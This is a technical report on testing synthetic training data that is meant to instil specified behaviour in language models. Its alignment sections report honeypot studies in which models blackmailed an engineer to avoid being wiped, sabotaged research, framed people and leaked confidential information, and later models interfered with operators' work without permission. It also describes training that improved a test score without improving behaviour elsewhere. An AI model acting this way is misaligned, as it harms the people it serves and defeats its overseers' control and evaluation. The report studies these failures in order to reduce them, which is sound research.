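# Software Testing Methods for Synthetic Behavioral Training Data

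## Synthetic behavioral data and the vocabulary of software testing

Synthetic behavioral data is text that language models write to teach another language model how to act. It starts from a behavioral specification, a written statement of how a model should act, such as the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A generation pipeline of prompts, models, filters and code turns the specification into a dataset, which is usually too big for anyone to read in full. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated about 18,000 documents from Claude's constitution, some 45 million tokens (words or parts of words), for experiments on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

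To find out whether such data teaches the intended behavior, a developer therefore needs automated checks. Software engineers need the same for large programs, and three of their methods might also work here: property-based testing, metamorphic testing and mutation testing. No published study appears to have applied all three to behavioral training data, so any account of how they would work there rests partly on analogy.

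### Finetuning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

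Finetuning continues training the same model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It adjusts the model's weights to make the responses in the data more probable. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant and increasingly to give that assistant a particular character and set of rules.

### The dosage clause

A small invented specification clause makes the rest easier to follow:

> When asked about a medicine's dose, the assistant gives the standard range and lists the factors that would change it. If the operator's system prompt says that the users are clinicians, the assistant gives full clinical detail without that caution. A user's claim to be a clinician does not trigger the exception.

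The operator is whoever deploys the model in a product. The system prompt is the block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation. Two yes-or-no facts give four cases:

| Operator identifies users as clinicians | User claims to be a clinician | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Standard range, plus what would change it |
| No | Yes | Standard range, plus what would change it |
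| Yes | No | Full clinical detail, no caution |
| Yes | Yes | Full clinical detail, no caution |

Suppose an online pharmacy's system prompt gives no information about the users. A user writes that she is a nurse and asks for the maximum adult dose of paracetamol. A conforming response gives the usual range, 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours and no more than 4 g in 24 hours. It adds that low body weight, liver disease, heavy drinking or taking another product containing paracetamol can lower the limit.

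A faulty response to the same message accepts the user's claim to be a nurse. It gives the same range, adds information on intravenous dosing by weight and how to interpret blood levels after an overdose, and omits the sentence about what lowers the limit. Every statement in it can be medically correct, but the response does not conform to the system prompt. It would conform if the operator had identified the users as hospital staff, so a checker that reads only the response cannot find the fault.

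### Three forms of data

Demonstrations are the simplest form. Each pairs a prompt with one response worth imitating, and supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to predict that response. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for a widely used finetuning library, gives such a record two fields, "prompt" and "completion". For the dosage clause, the prompt would contain the pharmacy's system prompt and the nurse's question, and the completion would contain the conforming answer.

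A preference pair has three fields: "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The two answers to the nurse would make a good pair, because they share a prompt and differ mainly in the behavior at issue. If a bug swapped "chosen" and "rejected", training on the pair would teach the model the opposite of the clause.

*SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs like this from OpenAI's model specification. It samples 8 to 13 rules, then an attacker model writes queries meant to provoke a violation and a defender model answers them. If a judge model finds that an answer breaks the sampled rules, that answer becomes the rejected response. The model to be trained is then given the rules and writes the chosen response. As published, the algorithm has no step for judging the chosen response, so one that also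 breaks a rule could end up in the training data.

Pretraining-style documents, by contrast, have no user and assistant formatting. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes them as meant to expose the model to facts, rules or motivations that should influence its later behavior. Each record has a single field, "text", and the model learns to predict all of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) calls training on such documents synthetic document finetuning and uses genres including blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories. A document for the dosage clause might be a magazine article about how pharmacy chatbots handle questions on dosing. If the article praised the chatbots for trusting anyone with medical training, it would misstate the clause even though it contained no faulty answer.

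### A generation pipeline, step by step

Published pipelines for generating conversations differ in detail, but a common order is specification, principles, scenarios, prompts, draft response, rewrite, filter and training file. Faults can enter at every step. The outline below mostly follows Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, and Lowet and Kurzeja, who adapted the method and counted some of the faults.

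The specification itself may have gaps or contradictions. Wang and colleagues expect rules to conflict and resolve the conflicts with a fixed priority order. For instance, a prohibition outranks an encouragement at the same stage of handling a request. They also concede that omissions and inconsistencies in the source document will limit the trained model. The dosage clause does not cover a user who mentions that she is a patient when the operator has identified the users as clinicians. The pipeline will still resolve such cases, possibly in different ways in different examples.

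Next, a model reads the specification and extracts principles. A principle is shorter than its source, and qualifications are the easiest part to lose. For example, "Give clinicians full clinical detail" accurately summarizes half the dosage clause but omits the condition that the operator must vouch for them. The error carries over to every later step that uses the principle.

The pipeline then expands each principle into many scenarios. Lowet and Kurzeja took 40 principles and generated 10 types of situation for each principle and 10 concrete situations for each type, or 4,000 situations in total. Document pipelines produce even more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that uses 11 key facts about a fictional setting, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. This gives 33,000 ideas, each of which is used to generate one to ten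 documents. The typical fault at this stage is a missing branch. If no scenario has a user claiming to be a clinician while the operator gives no such information, the dataset doesn't cover the clause's boundary, even though every record may conform.

A model writes a system prompt and a user message from each scenario. Kutasov and colleagues had to correct user messages in which people introduced themselves by name or supplied far more context than real users do, system prompts that claimed tools the model did not have, and too many openings with "You are". Lowet and Kurzeja found that 33.6% of their system prompts opened with the label "Deployment context:" because of a phrase in their own template. They stripped the label from nearly all records and reworded the template. They also report that the generator refused to draft about 10% of the prompts. Those refusals probably fell on the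 more sensitive scenarios, in which case the missing prompts were not a random sample.

A stock phrase can teach the model a shortcut if it correlates with the behavior. If that label appeared only in system prompts for clinicians, for example, the model could learn to drop the caution whenever the label appears, whoever the users are. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which trains small models to route legal documents, checks for such shortcuts with a simple classifier that is given only surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase. The classifier must not predict the intended answer better than chance. The paper also plants shortcuts to confirm that the test can detect them. Unusually, its pipeline uses code to set the intended answer for each example before the text is written.

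A model then drafts the response, often with the relevant part of the specification temporarily in its system prompt. The draft may break the rule or be a refusal. A bug in the code can be harder to notice. If the script fails to remove the temporary text before training, the model is trained to follow a rule that is in its prompt but will be absent in deployment.

In the rewrite, a fresh instance of the model reads the transcript and the specification, then revises the response to fit the specification better. A cautious model could put the warning back into an answer meant for clinicians. When the prompt is rewritten instead, the old answer may no longer suit it. Lowet and Kurzeja avoid this by discarding the first response and sampling another after changing the prompt.

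The filter usually combines code with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or classify text against a criterion. For advice transcripts, Lowet and Kurzeja required scores of at least 9 out of 10 for agreement with the constitution and 8 out of 10 for realism, and removed placeholder text and fabricated links. Refusals and filtering reduced 4,000 scenarios to 1,960 records. A judge can let bad records through, but it can also discard some kinds of good records more than others. For example, a judge that marks down any dosing answer without a caution would remove answers that rightly omit one, and checking the surviving records individually would not reveal the problem.

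Last, code converts the records into a training file. It inserts markers between speakers, splits the text into tokens and builds a loss mask, which selects the tokens that the model learns to predict. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 faults in training runs at Amazon across three frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued without raising an error and its loss, the measure of prediction error, fell as usual. In 12 of the 61, the tokens or masks differed from what the model's official release called for. One mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. Simple checks can catch some of these faults. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends asserting that the mask is as long as the token sequence, selects at least one token, and excludes system and user text, which the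 model would otherwise learn to imitate.

A few faulty records can greatly change a model's behavior. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when assigning trading ships, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. On test cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit, the figure fell to 13%. The setting is artificial, and the other 98% of the examples gave no evidence either way, so nothing in the finetuning data counteracted the 164. But parts of real datasets have the same structure. In the dosage table, the first and last rows fit the clause, but they equally fit the wrong rule "believe the user". Only the two middle rows distinguish the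 two rules, so a few faulty records in cases like those could outweigh many correct ones elsewhere.

### Terms from software testing

The system under test is whatever the tester runs and observes. A fault is a defect in that system, such as a wrong line of code or a wrong instruction in a prompt template. A failure is the wrong behavior that appears when an input triggers the fault. For example, if a template includes an instruction to accept stated credentials, the fault exists from the start, but no failure appears until a scenario includes a user who states credentials.

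To recognize a failure, a tester needs a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is acceptable. This is easy for a program that sorts numbers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "oracle problem" for cases where the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain. Answers about paracetamol present this problem because countless wordings would satisfy the dosage clause. Conventional code can also lack adequate oracles. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined 313 bug fixes and more than 7,700 test functions in two language-model libraries, and found that most of the bugs had gone undetected because of inadequate oracles, test cases or test drivers (the code that sets up and runs a test).

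Property-based testing generates many inputs automatically and checks a property, a statement that must hold for all of them. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a known way and checks a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output must change or stay the same. Mutation testing measures how well checks detect faults. It plants one deliberate fault in each of many copies of an artifact, called mutants, and counts how many mutants the checks detect.

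### Code, dataset and trained model

For behavioral data, the system under test can be the pipeline's code, the dataset or the trained model. Code that parses, filters and masks records is ordinary software and often has exact oracles. Wen and colleagues, for example, require every row of tokens and labels to equal a reference built from the model's official template.

A dataset does not run, so testing it means reading its records and either checking whether each one obeys the specification or counting how many fall into each row of a table like the one above. Code that works perfectly can still produce a faulty dataset, because the error may be in a prompt or in a generating model's tendencies.

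The trained model does run, so a tester can ask it the nurse's question. But its answer also depends on the base model, the rest of the training data and the training settings. A model that believes the nurse may have learned to do so from faulty records, or it may have had the habit before finetuning, which included too few examples to remove it. The result also depends on what the tester asks. Baines and colleagues found that their 90% and 13% models discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates in conversation and differed only on the ship assignments.

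## Three things "encoding a specification" can mean

A developer who claims that a dataset encodes a specification may mean that every record follows the specification, that the records together cover all of it, or that a model trained on them will follow it. A dataset can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

### Conformance, coverage and training effect

A dataset conforms to a specification if each record, judged on its own, obeys it. In practice, developers estimate the share of records that conform and decide how many faults they can tolerate.

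Coverage is a property of the whole dataset. A dataset covers a specification if its records together exercise every clause, exception and boundary that matters. Someone must first list those cases. For the dosage clause, the four rows of its table are enough. A record counts toward coverage if it contains one of the listed cases, even if its response is wrong.

Training effect is the change in a given model's behavior after training on the dataset. Let b(M) be the share of test prompts on which model M behaves as specified, and let M′ be the same model after training. The effect is b(M′) − b(M).

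Finetuning itself may cause some of the change, so a control dataset helps. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on a public dataset of ordinary tool use, and the rate at which the model leaked confidential information in a test scenario rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Three invented datasets for the dosage clause show how the senses separate:

| Dataset | Conforms? | Covers all four cases? | Does the trained model follow the clause? |
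|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 correct answers, all from cases where operator and user both indicate a clinician or neither does | Yes | No | Perhaps not: "believe the user" fits the data equally well |
| 2,500 records for each case, but a template error makes the assistant accept unverified claims | No | Yes | No |
| 500 records about unverified nurses, of which 50 wrongly accept the claim | No | No | Possibly, if the model already handled the other three cases |

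The 500 records could work because nine in ten of them counter the model's only mistake. If the starting model instead never omitted the caution for anyone, the same records would not fix its handling of the clinician exception.

Training data can conform to a specification without covering it, as a Google DeepMind team found while training Gemini 3 Flash. To teach "appropriate agency", the team generated examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when a question was underspecified. Each example was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?", presumably because the data had too few clear questions with direct answers.

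Training data can also change how a model behaves under clauses the data never mentions. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, and tested them on 66. Training on one value shifted others, and similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted which ones shifted (a rank correlation of 0.05). Training on the dosage clause might make a model more suspicious of users in general, and rereading the clause would not reveal this.

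### The same action with different training effects

The best evidence that conforming data can have little effect comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to remove a known failure from Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* had described the failure a year earlier. In its fictional scenarios, models had no ethical way to achieve their goals, and they consistently chose harm over failure. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that an engineer plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

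Scenarios like this are called honeypots because they tempt the model with an unethical route to its goal. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results across three of them: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Their main test model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of runs. It was pretrained before the blackmail study was published, so it could not have learned about the test during pretraining.

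The researchers first tried training data that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, and an LLM judge kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced misalignment only to 15%. Filtering by the score of a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, did even worse. They think this model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

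Next they added a description of values to the system prompt when sampling responses, then removed it before training. In the best version, they told the model to admit uncertainty, act openly, oppose deception, argue against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The judge again kept only transcripts with the right action. This time misalignment fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Scaling the method up to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

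Two published excerpts illustrate the change. In one, sampled without added values, an assistant that assesses damage to ships weighs safety against speed at length and then rules out sabotaging a rival system. In the other, sampled with added values, an assistant considers its obligations, observes that altering performance data would be falsification, calls the metric inadequate, and plans to object through proper channels. Both assistants refuse, but the second spends more of its text on its reasons.

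A check on the action alone tests whether the assistant took the unethical option. After filtering, no transcript in either dataset shows it doing so. The check therefore gives the same result for the data that led to 15% and the data that led to 3%, and a larger sample or a more accurate judge would not change that.

A check on the reasoning might separate them. If the specification covers how the model should think as well as what it should do, the thinner responses could count as nonconforming. But a developer has to know that the reasoning matters before writing such a check, and in this case that knowledge came from training models and comparing them.

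Dixit found a similar blind spot with harmful data. Training on about 1,000 synthetic records of tool use, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another program without permission, raised leaking from 4.6% to 24.9%. After another model deleted the harmful steps, training on the cleaned records still gave 24.6%, while records written as harmless from the start gave 15.5%. Deleting every visible fault therefore made no measurable difference to leaking, though the test used a single prompt per scenario, so the exact sizes may not generalize.

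One possible reason is that deleting bad examples does not add good ones. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on a stronger Gemini model's responses to 10,000 prompts. The trained model tended to doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing their responses with ones from other models removed the tendency.

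### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments was "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. It contained no honeypots. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses that can act without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up approval.

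About 3 million tokens of this data matched about 85 million tokens of near-evaluation data. The pipeline split the constitution into sections, generated scenarios, drafted a prompt, rewrote the prompt, sampled a response and then rewrote the response.

The researchers then removed one step at a time (ablation). Without the prompt rewrite, misalignment was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's roughly 1%. Without the response rewrite, it was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. Almost all the benefit depended on this final rewrite, even though the model that wrote the drafts had already been instructed to follow the constitution.

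An action check would be even less useful here because the assistant takes no action. The closest equivalent is checking whether it advised the user to break a rule. Some unrevised drafts may have failed that check too, so this ablation demonstrates the point less clearly than the honeypot experiment, where the filter made the actions equal.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, reports comparable results with another model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The model wrote single-turn dilemmas from a specification, graded its own answers and trained on the best ones. Its average rate of blackmail, leaking and lethal action in agentic tests fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. A reinforcement learning version, which rewards the model's own attempts, reached 9.0%. When the researchers used the first valid draft of each task, without checking or revising it, the rate was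 20.3%. Blackmail accounts for the whole increase, so the benefit of revision may be narrower than the average suggests.

Their comparison data also shows a limit of conformance checks. For a simpler set of prompts, the researchers skipped filtering with the specification judge because every sampled response written with the specification in view already passed. Training on those responses left misalignment at 11.6%, three times the rate with the better tasks. The prompts differed as well as the responses, but this evidence suggests that the judge's approval could not predict the gap.

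The reason the rewritten responses work better is less certain. Kutasov and colleagues believe that examples with good reasons teach more than examples of good actions alone. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested a small version of this idea. They trained Qwen3-4B on math solutions with the final answer in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other kinds of question. The rate was 10.3% with examples alone and 94.5% when a sentence before each response stated that the assistant always boxes its answers.

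That supports the explanation, but a neutral sentence saying the question was one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and the researchers cannot explain why. Boxing answers is a far simpler behavior than resisting blackmail, but the result is a reason to doubt any quick explanation of which feature of a text produced its effect.

### What the safety data left out

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's behavioral training might have encouraged it by accident, it might have spread from training for other skills, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with habits from pretraining. They favor the third explanation. Most of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat with no agentic tool use, whereas in the honeypots the model reads email and acts through tools. They suspect that the model treated the prompt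 as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in fiction.

Two observations fit this account. Misalignment was higher when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had attached to the Claude character. Further reinforcement learning lowered misalignment, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused the misalignment.

In this report's terms, this was a failure of coverage. The chat records could all have conformed, and a checklist of the constitution's clauses might have shown nothing missing, because the gap was in the setting. Similarly, a coverage measure for the dosage clause would have to include more than its four cases, such as a version where the assistant can look up a patient's record.

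Another experiment varied reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests. The researchers left the user messages unchanged but added more varied system prompts and tool definitions, which describe programs the model can call, though no task required the tools. The model improved faster on the honeypots when these versions were mixed in, and the difference was small but significant. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the result doesn't establish how much the tools contributed by themselves.

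An alternative is to train on data that imitates the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that training close to the evaluation lowered the blackmail score but did not improve results on a held-out automated audit, a broader set of tests that the training did not imitate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such data. After training on near-evaluation data, the score is therefore a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. The model trained on the advice data, by contrast, had the best overall result of the experimental models on an older version of the audit.

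Training on documents can change a model's behavior even when the documents don't cover the tested scenario. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail. A large mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and adding about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

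The researchers also converted documents into questions and answers with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better, and invented less about it, than models trained on the questions and answers. Recall correlated with lower blackmail rates, which suggests that the models had done more than memorize the text. However, Google DeepMind's early document-trained models could name the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

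### How far the results extend

Kutasov and colleagues note that their work comes from one laboratory, with its own training system, and mostly uses two sizes of Claude model. They also note that their evaluations are finite, so a score of zero does not rule out misbehavior in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested new scenarios and found that later models, including Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes interfered with their operators' work without permission.

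Two other groups, Zhang and colleagues and Google DeepMind, have since reproduced part of the main result. Google DeepMind adapted the pipeline to Gemini 3 Flash and found that training on single-turn advice brought mild to significant improvements on all four of its safety evaluations, which included agentic tasks and long adversarial conversations. The benefit of such data is therefore unlikely to be specific to Claude, although neither group repeated Anthropic's exact comparison between filtered and value-guided honeypot responses.

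It is still unclear how long the effect lasts. In Anthropic's tests, models that started reinforcement learning better aligned stayed ahead throughout, but the training tasks targeted harmlessness. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two Qwen3-32B models on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model that had only been finetuned had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one that had first trained on documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. A developer who measures the effect before the last stage of training may need to measure it again afterward.

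### What each testing method can address

Property-based testing applies to conformance and coverage. A property can require each response to an unverified nurse to include the caution, or require the dataset to contain enough examples involving unverified nurses. Property-based testing cannot show that a model will learn from those examples.

Metamorphic testing mainly addresses conformance, especially where no single answer is correct. For example, if two prompts differ only in whether the user claims to be a clinician, the responses may be worded differently but should contain the same amount of clinical detail. Testers can apply the same relation to a trained model to measure part of the training effect, but only after paying for the training.

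Mutation testing tests the checks themselves. A tester plants a fault in the data to see whether a conformance or coverage check detects it. Training a model on the faulty data can also show whether the final evaluation detects the fault. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they removed the response rewrite. The honeypot score rose to 19%, so that evaluation could detect the missing rewrite.

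## Test oracles for behavior that has no exact right answer

A tester can generate ten thousand questions about paracetamol, but without a test oracle the answers test nothing.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. It treats an oracle as a function that takes a record of the tester's actions and the system's responses, and returns true or false. The function is partial, so it may give no verdict on some records. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false.

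A ground truth is an imaginary oracle that is always right. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For a filter on training data, soundness means that no violation gets through, and completeness means that no good record is lost. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a filter that deletes every record is sound and one that keeps every record is complete.

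Barr and colleagues sort automatic oracles into three kinds. Specified oracles compare behavior with a formal specification. Derived oracles rely on another artifact, such as an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles catch behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as crashes. Where none of these is adequate, a person has to decide whether the behavior is correct. Behavioral data has a specification, but it is written in ordinary English, so someone or something has to interpret it.

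A language model can now do the interpreting, which raises the question of what justifies its verdict. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as oracles for software. They distinguish the mechanism that produces a verdict from its source of authority, which is whatever someone would cite to defend the verdict. Just over half of the studies used no specification.

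The same distinction applies to training data. A judge that receives the dosage clause can base its verdict on it. If a developer asks the judge only whether an answer about dosing is responsible, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, which may favor cautioning every user.

### Code checks

The strictest oracle is a program, which gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute to run on every record. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to build checks for language-model outputs. The practitioners generally preferred code for checking formats, counts and required or banned phrases, and a language model for fuzzier criteria.

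For the dosage clause, code can check whether a record has a system prompt, whether temporary pipeline instructions remain in it, and whether "4 g" appears in the response. It cannot reliably check whether the response includes the caution. A search for an expected phrase such as "body weight" would wrongly accept "This dose applies regardless of body weight" and miss the caution in "take less if you are very slight."

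Code can also apply the wrong rule without error. In the EvalGen study, participants extracting names from tweets wanted no hashtags in the output, and two of them received the same check for the hashtag symbol. The check suited the participant who wanted "#Nike" to become "Nike", but it did not test what the other wanted, which was to leave Nike out altogether.

### Labels fixed before the text is written

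A pipeline can avoid some of the interpretation by choosing the facts first, as *Narrow Decision Models* does for court communications. Its data engine samples a structured description of each document, including the type of legal act, the deadline and whether a court has granted an injunction. Frozen rules then compute the labels. For example, an injunction against the institution makes the urgency at least level 3.

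The same design would suit the dosage clause, although no published pipeline appears to use it for assistant behavior. Code would pick the two yes-or-no values, look up the required response in the four-row table, and pass the values and the response to the writing model. No judge would have to work out later which row a record was meant for, and measuring coverage would start with counting the records for each row.

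But the label describes the plan, and the text may depart from it. Suppose the plan calls for an operator who has not identified the users as clinicians, and the model writes "You assist staff at St Mary's Hospital." Some readers would take that as identifying clinicians. To catch similar errors, the legal pipeline uses a classifier that must recognize the intended type of act in each text template it was not trained on. The developers rewrite any template that reads as a different act. For the dosage clause, a second model that is not given the plan could try to recover the two facts from the finished prompt.

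There is some evidence that labels fixed in advance agree with human judgment. *PADMÉ* (2026) synthesizes pairs to test evaluators of AI agents and fixes the preferred answer in each pair during synthesis. Three human raters reached 0.383 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. When the researchers replaced one rater at a time with the synthetic label, the average rose to 0.496. The label therefore agreed with the raters better than they agreed with one another, though 0.496 still reflects a lot of disagreement.

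Even a perfect label for the dosage clause settles only what the response should be. Something else must check what the model actually wrote.

### Human review

A human reviewer can apply the whole clause, recognize a caution in any wording, and notice when a literal reading would be absurd. But at one minute per record, one reviewer would need about 20 working weeks to check 50,000 records, so people normally review samples. The reviewer also needs the right knowledge, because a layperson might pass an answer that gives the wrong maximum dose.

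Human judges also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life.

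Annotators seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators judged whether responses agreed with a user inappropriately, and each pair's finalized labels matched on 91% to 97% of items. Checking whether a response lists what would change a dose is more like this task than like choosing the better of two reports.

### LLM judges with rubrics

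An LLM judge can read every record and recognize paraphrases. A rubric breaks the clause into smaller questions for it. For the dosage clause these might be:

- Did the operator identify the users as clinicians?
- Does the response give the standard range?
- Does it list factors that would change the dose?
- Does it give full clinical detail?

Code can then combine the answers using the four-row table. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends this for its urgency ratings, because a model that rates urgency directly may judge every factor correctly and still combine them wrongly. Combining the answers in code removes that error and shows which answer led to the verdict, but the individual answers still have to be right.

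The rubric can itself be faulty. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used a language model to extract testable rules from 11 policy documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications. An expert judged 94.6% of 56 sampled rules faithful to the source, but the expert's notes showed that extraction tended to drop qualifiers, which inflates the violation count. A dosage rubric that lost its exception for identified clinicians would flag every correct answer to them as a violation.

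A judge also cannot settle cases the clause leaves open, such as that of the self-described patient, but it will usually return a verdict anyway.

### What a judge's errors do to a dataset

Suppose that 2% of 50,000 records violate the dosage clause. A judge has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of violations, and 95% specificity, meaning that it passes 95% of conforming records. The expected counts are:

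| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the clause | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Conforms | 2,450 | 46,550 | 49,000 |
| Total | 3,250 | 46,750 | 50,000 |

Only a quarter of the 3,250 flagged records are real violations. Deleting them all lowers the share of violations from 2% to about 0.4%, but also removes 2,450 good records. If the developer reports the flagged rate of 6.5% as the violation rate, the report overstates the true rate by more than a factor of three.

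The true rate can be recovered if both error rates are known. Let p be the true violation rate, q the flagged rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from conforming records that it wrongly flags:

q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%. The formula estimates how many violations there are but does not help find them.

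When violations are rare, the estimate also depends heavily on the assumed specificity. With the same flagged rate, assuming a specificity of 94% would give an estimate of 0.7%, and assuming 96% would give 3.3%. Sensitivity matters much less, with values of 70% and 90% giving estimates of 2.3% and 1.8%. A developer would need to hand-check about 1,800 conforming records to measure specificity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 records would contain only about 20 violations. Planting violations, as in mutation testing, supplies more, but planted violations may be easier to spot than natural ones.

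Another approach is to check samples of both the flagged and the passed records. Rhodes and Singer made this kind of correction to a different measurement. Their panel of models judged which rules an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response, and it admitted 68.0% of the rules in AI developers' specifications. In a blinded sample, an expert agreed with 94.4% of the admissions and would have admitted 55.6% of the rejected rules. The corrected rate is therefore 0.680 × 0.944 + 0.320 × 0.556, or 82.0%. This figure is rough because it rests on one expert and 60 items across all types of document. For the dosage data, the method would need a large sample of passed records, because only about one in 234 of them is a violation.

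These calculations treat the dataset as a whole, so they can hide a high violation rate in one group of records. Suppose all 1,000 violations fall among 2,000 records in which a user claims to be a clinician and the operator has not confirmed it. With the same error rates, filtering leaves 200 violations and 950 conforming records in that group. Overall, 99.6% of the remaining records conform, but 17% of those in the group are violations, and this group contains the records that show how the clause differs from "believe the user". A developer should estimate the violation rate separately for each type of case, using error rates measured on that type, since a judge may make more mistakes on some types than on others.

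### Panels of judges

Several judges can vote on each record. If three judges have the error rates above and err independently, a majority vote has a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 99.3%. On the same 50,000 records, it would flag about 1,250, of which 896 would be real violations. If one vote were enough to flag a record, the panel would miss 8 violations but flag about 7,000 good records.

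The judges' errors are probably not independent, because language models learn from overlapping data and judges that read the same unclear sentence may make the same mistake. If three judges all wrongly accept full detail for nurses, a majority vote won't catch the faulty answers. Mughal and Bilal similarly argue that, for software oracles, agreement among several programs written by one model is weaker evidence than agreement with an independently developed program.

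The voting rule can matter more than anything else about the panel. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's specification. Among the scenarios where the models' answers differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% by majority vote and in 49.4% when a flag from any one judge counted as a failure.

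### Reconstructing principles from the data

In the loosest oracle, a model reads a sample of the data without seeing the specification and proposes the principles that the data seems to follow. The developer then compares these with the specification. Inverse constitutional AI is a version of this method for preference pairs. It also tests how well a model that follows the proposed principles can reproduce the original choices.

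If the dosage data leaves out the cases where operator and user differ, a model might propose the rule "match the level of detail to the user's expertise", which would make the missing operator condition easy to see. The method could also reveal unwritten rules, such as opening every answer with thanks, that a rubric based on the clause wouldn't cover.

Asking a model to summarize a dataset and propose the principle behind it is a poor way to find rare faults. A summary of 50,000 records will probably not mention a mistake in 200 of them. The proposed principle may also be only one of several that fit the data. A model already trained on examples of careful assistants might even propose the intended rule when the data doesn't support it.

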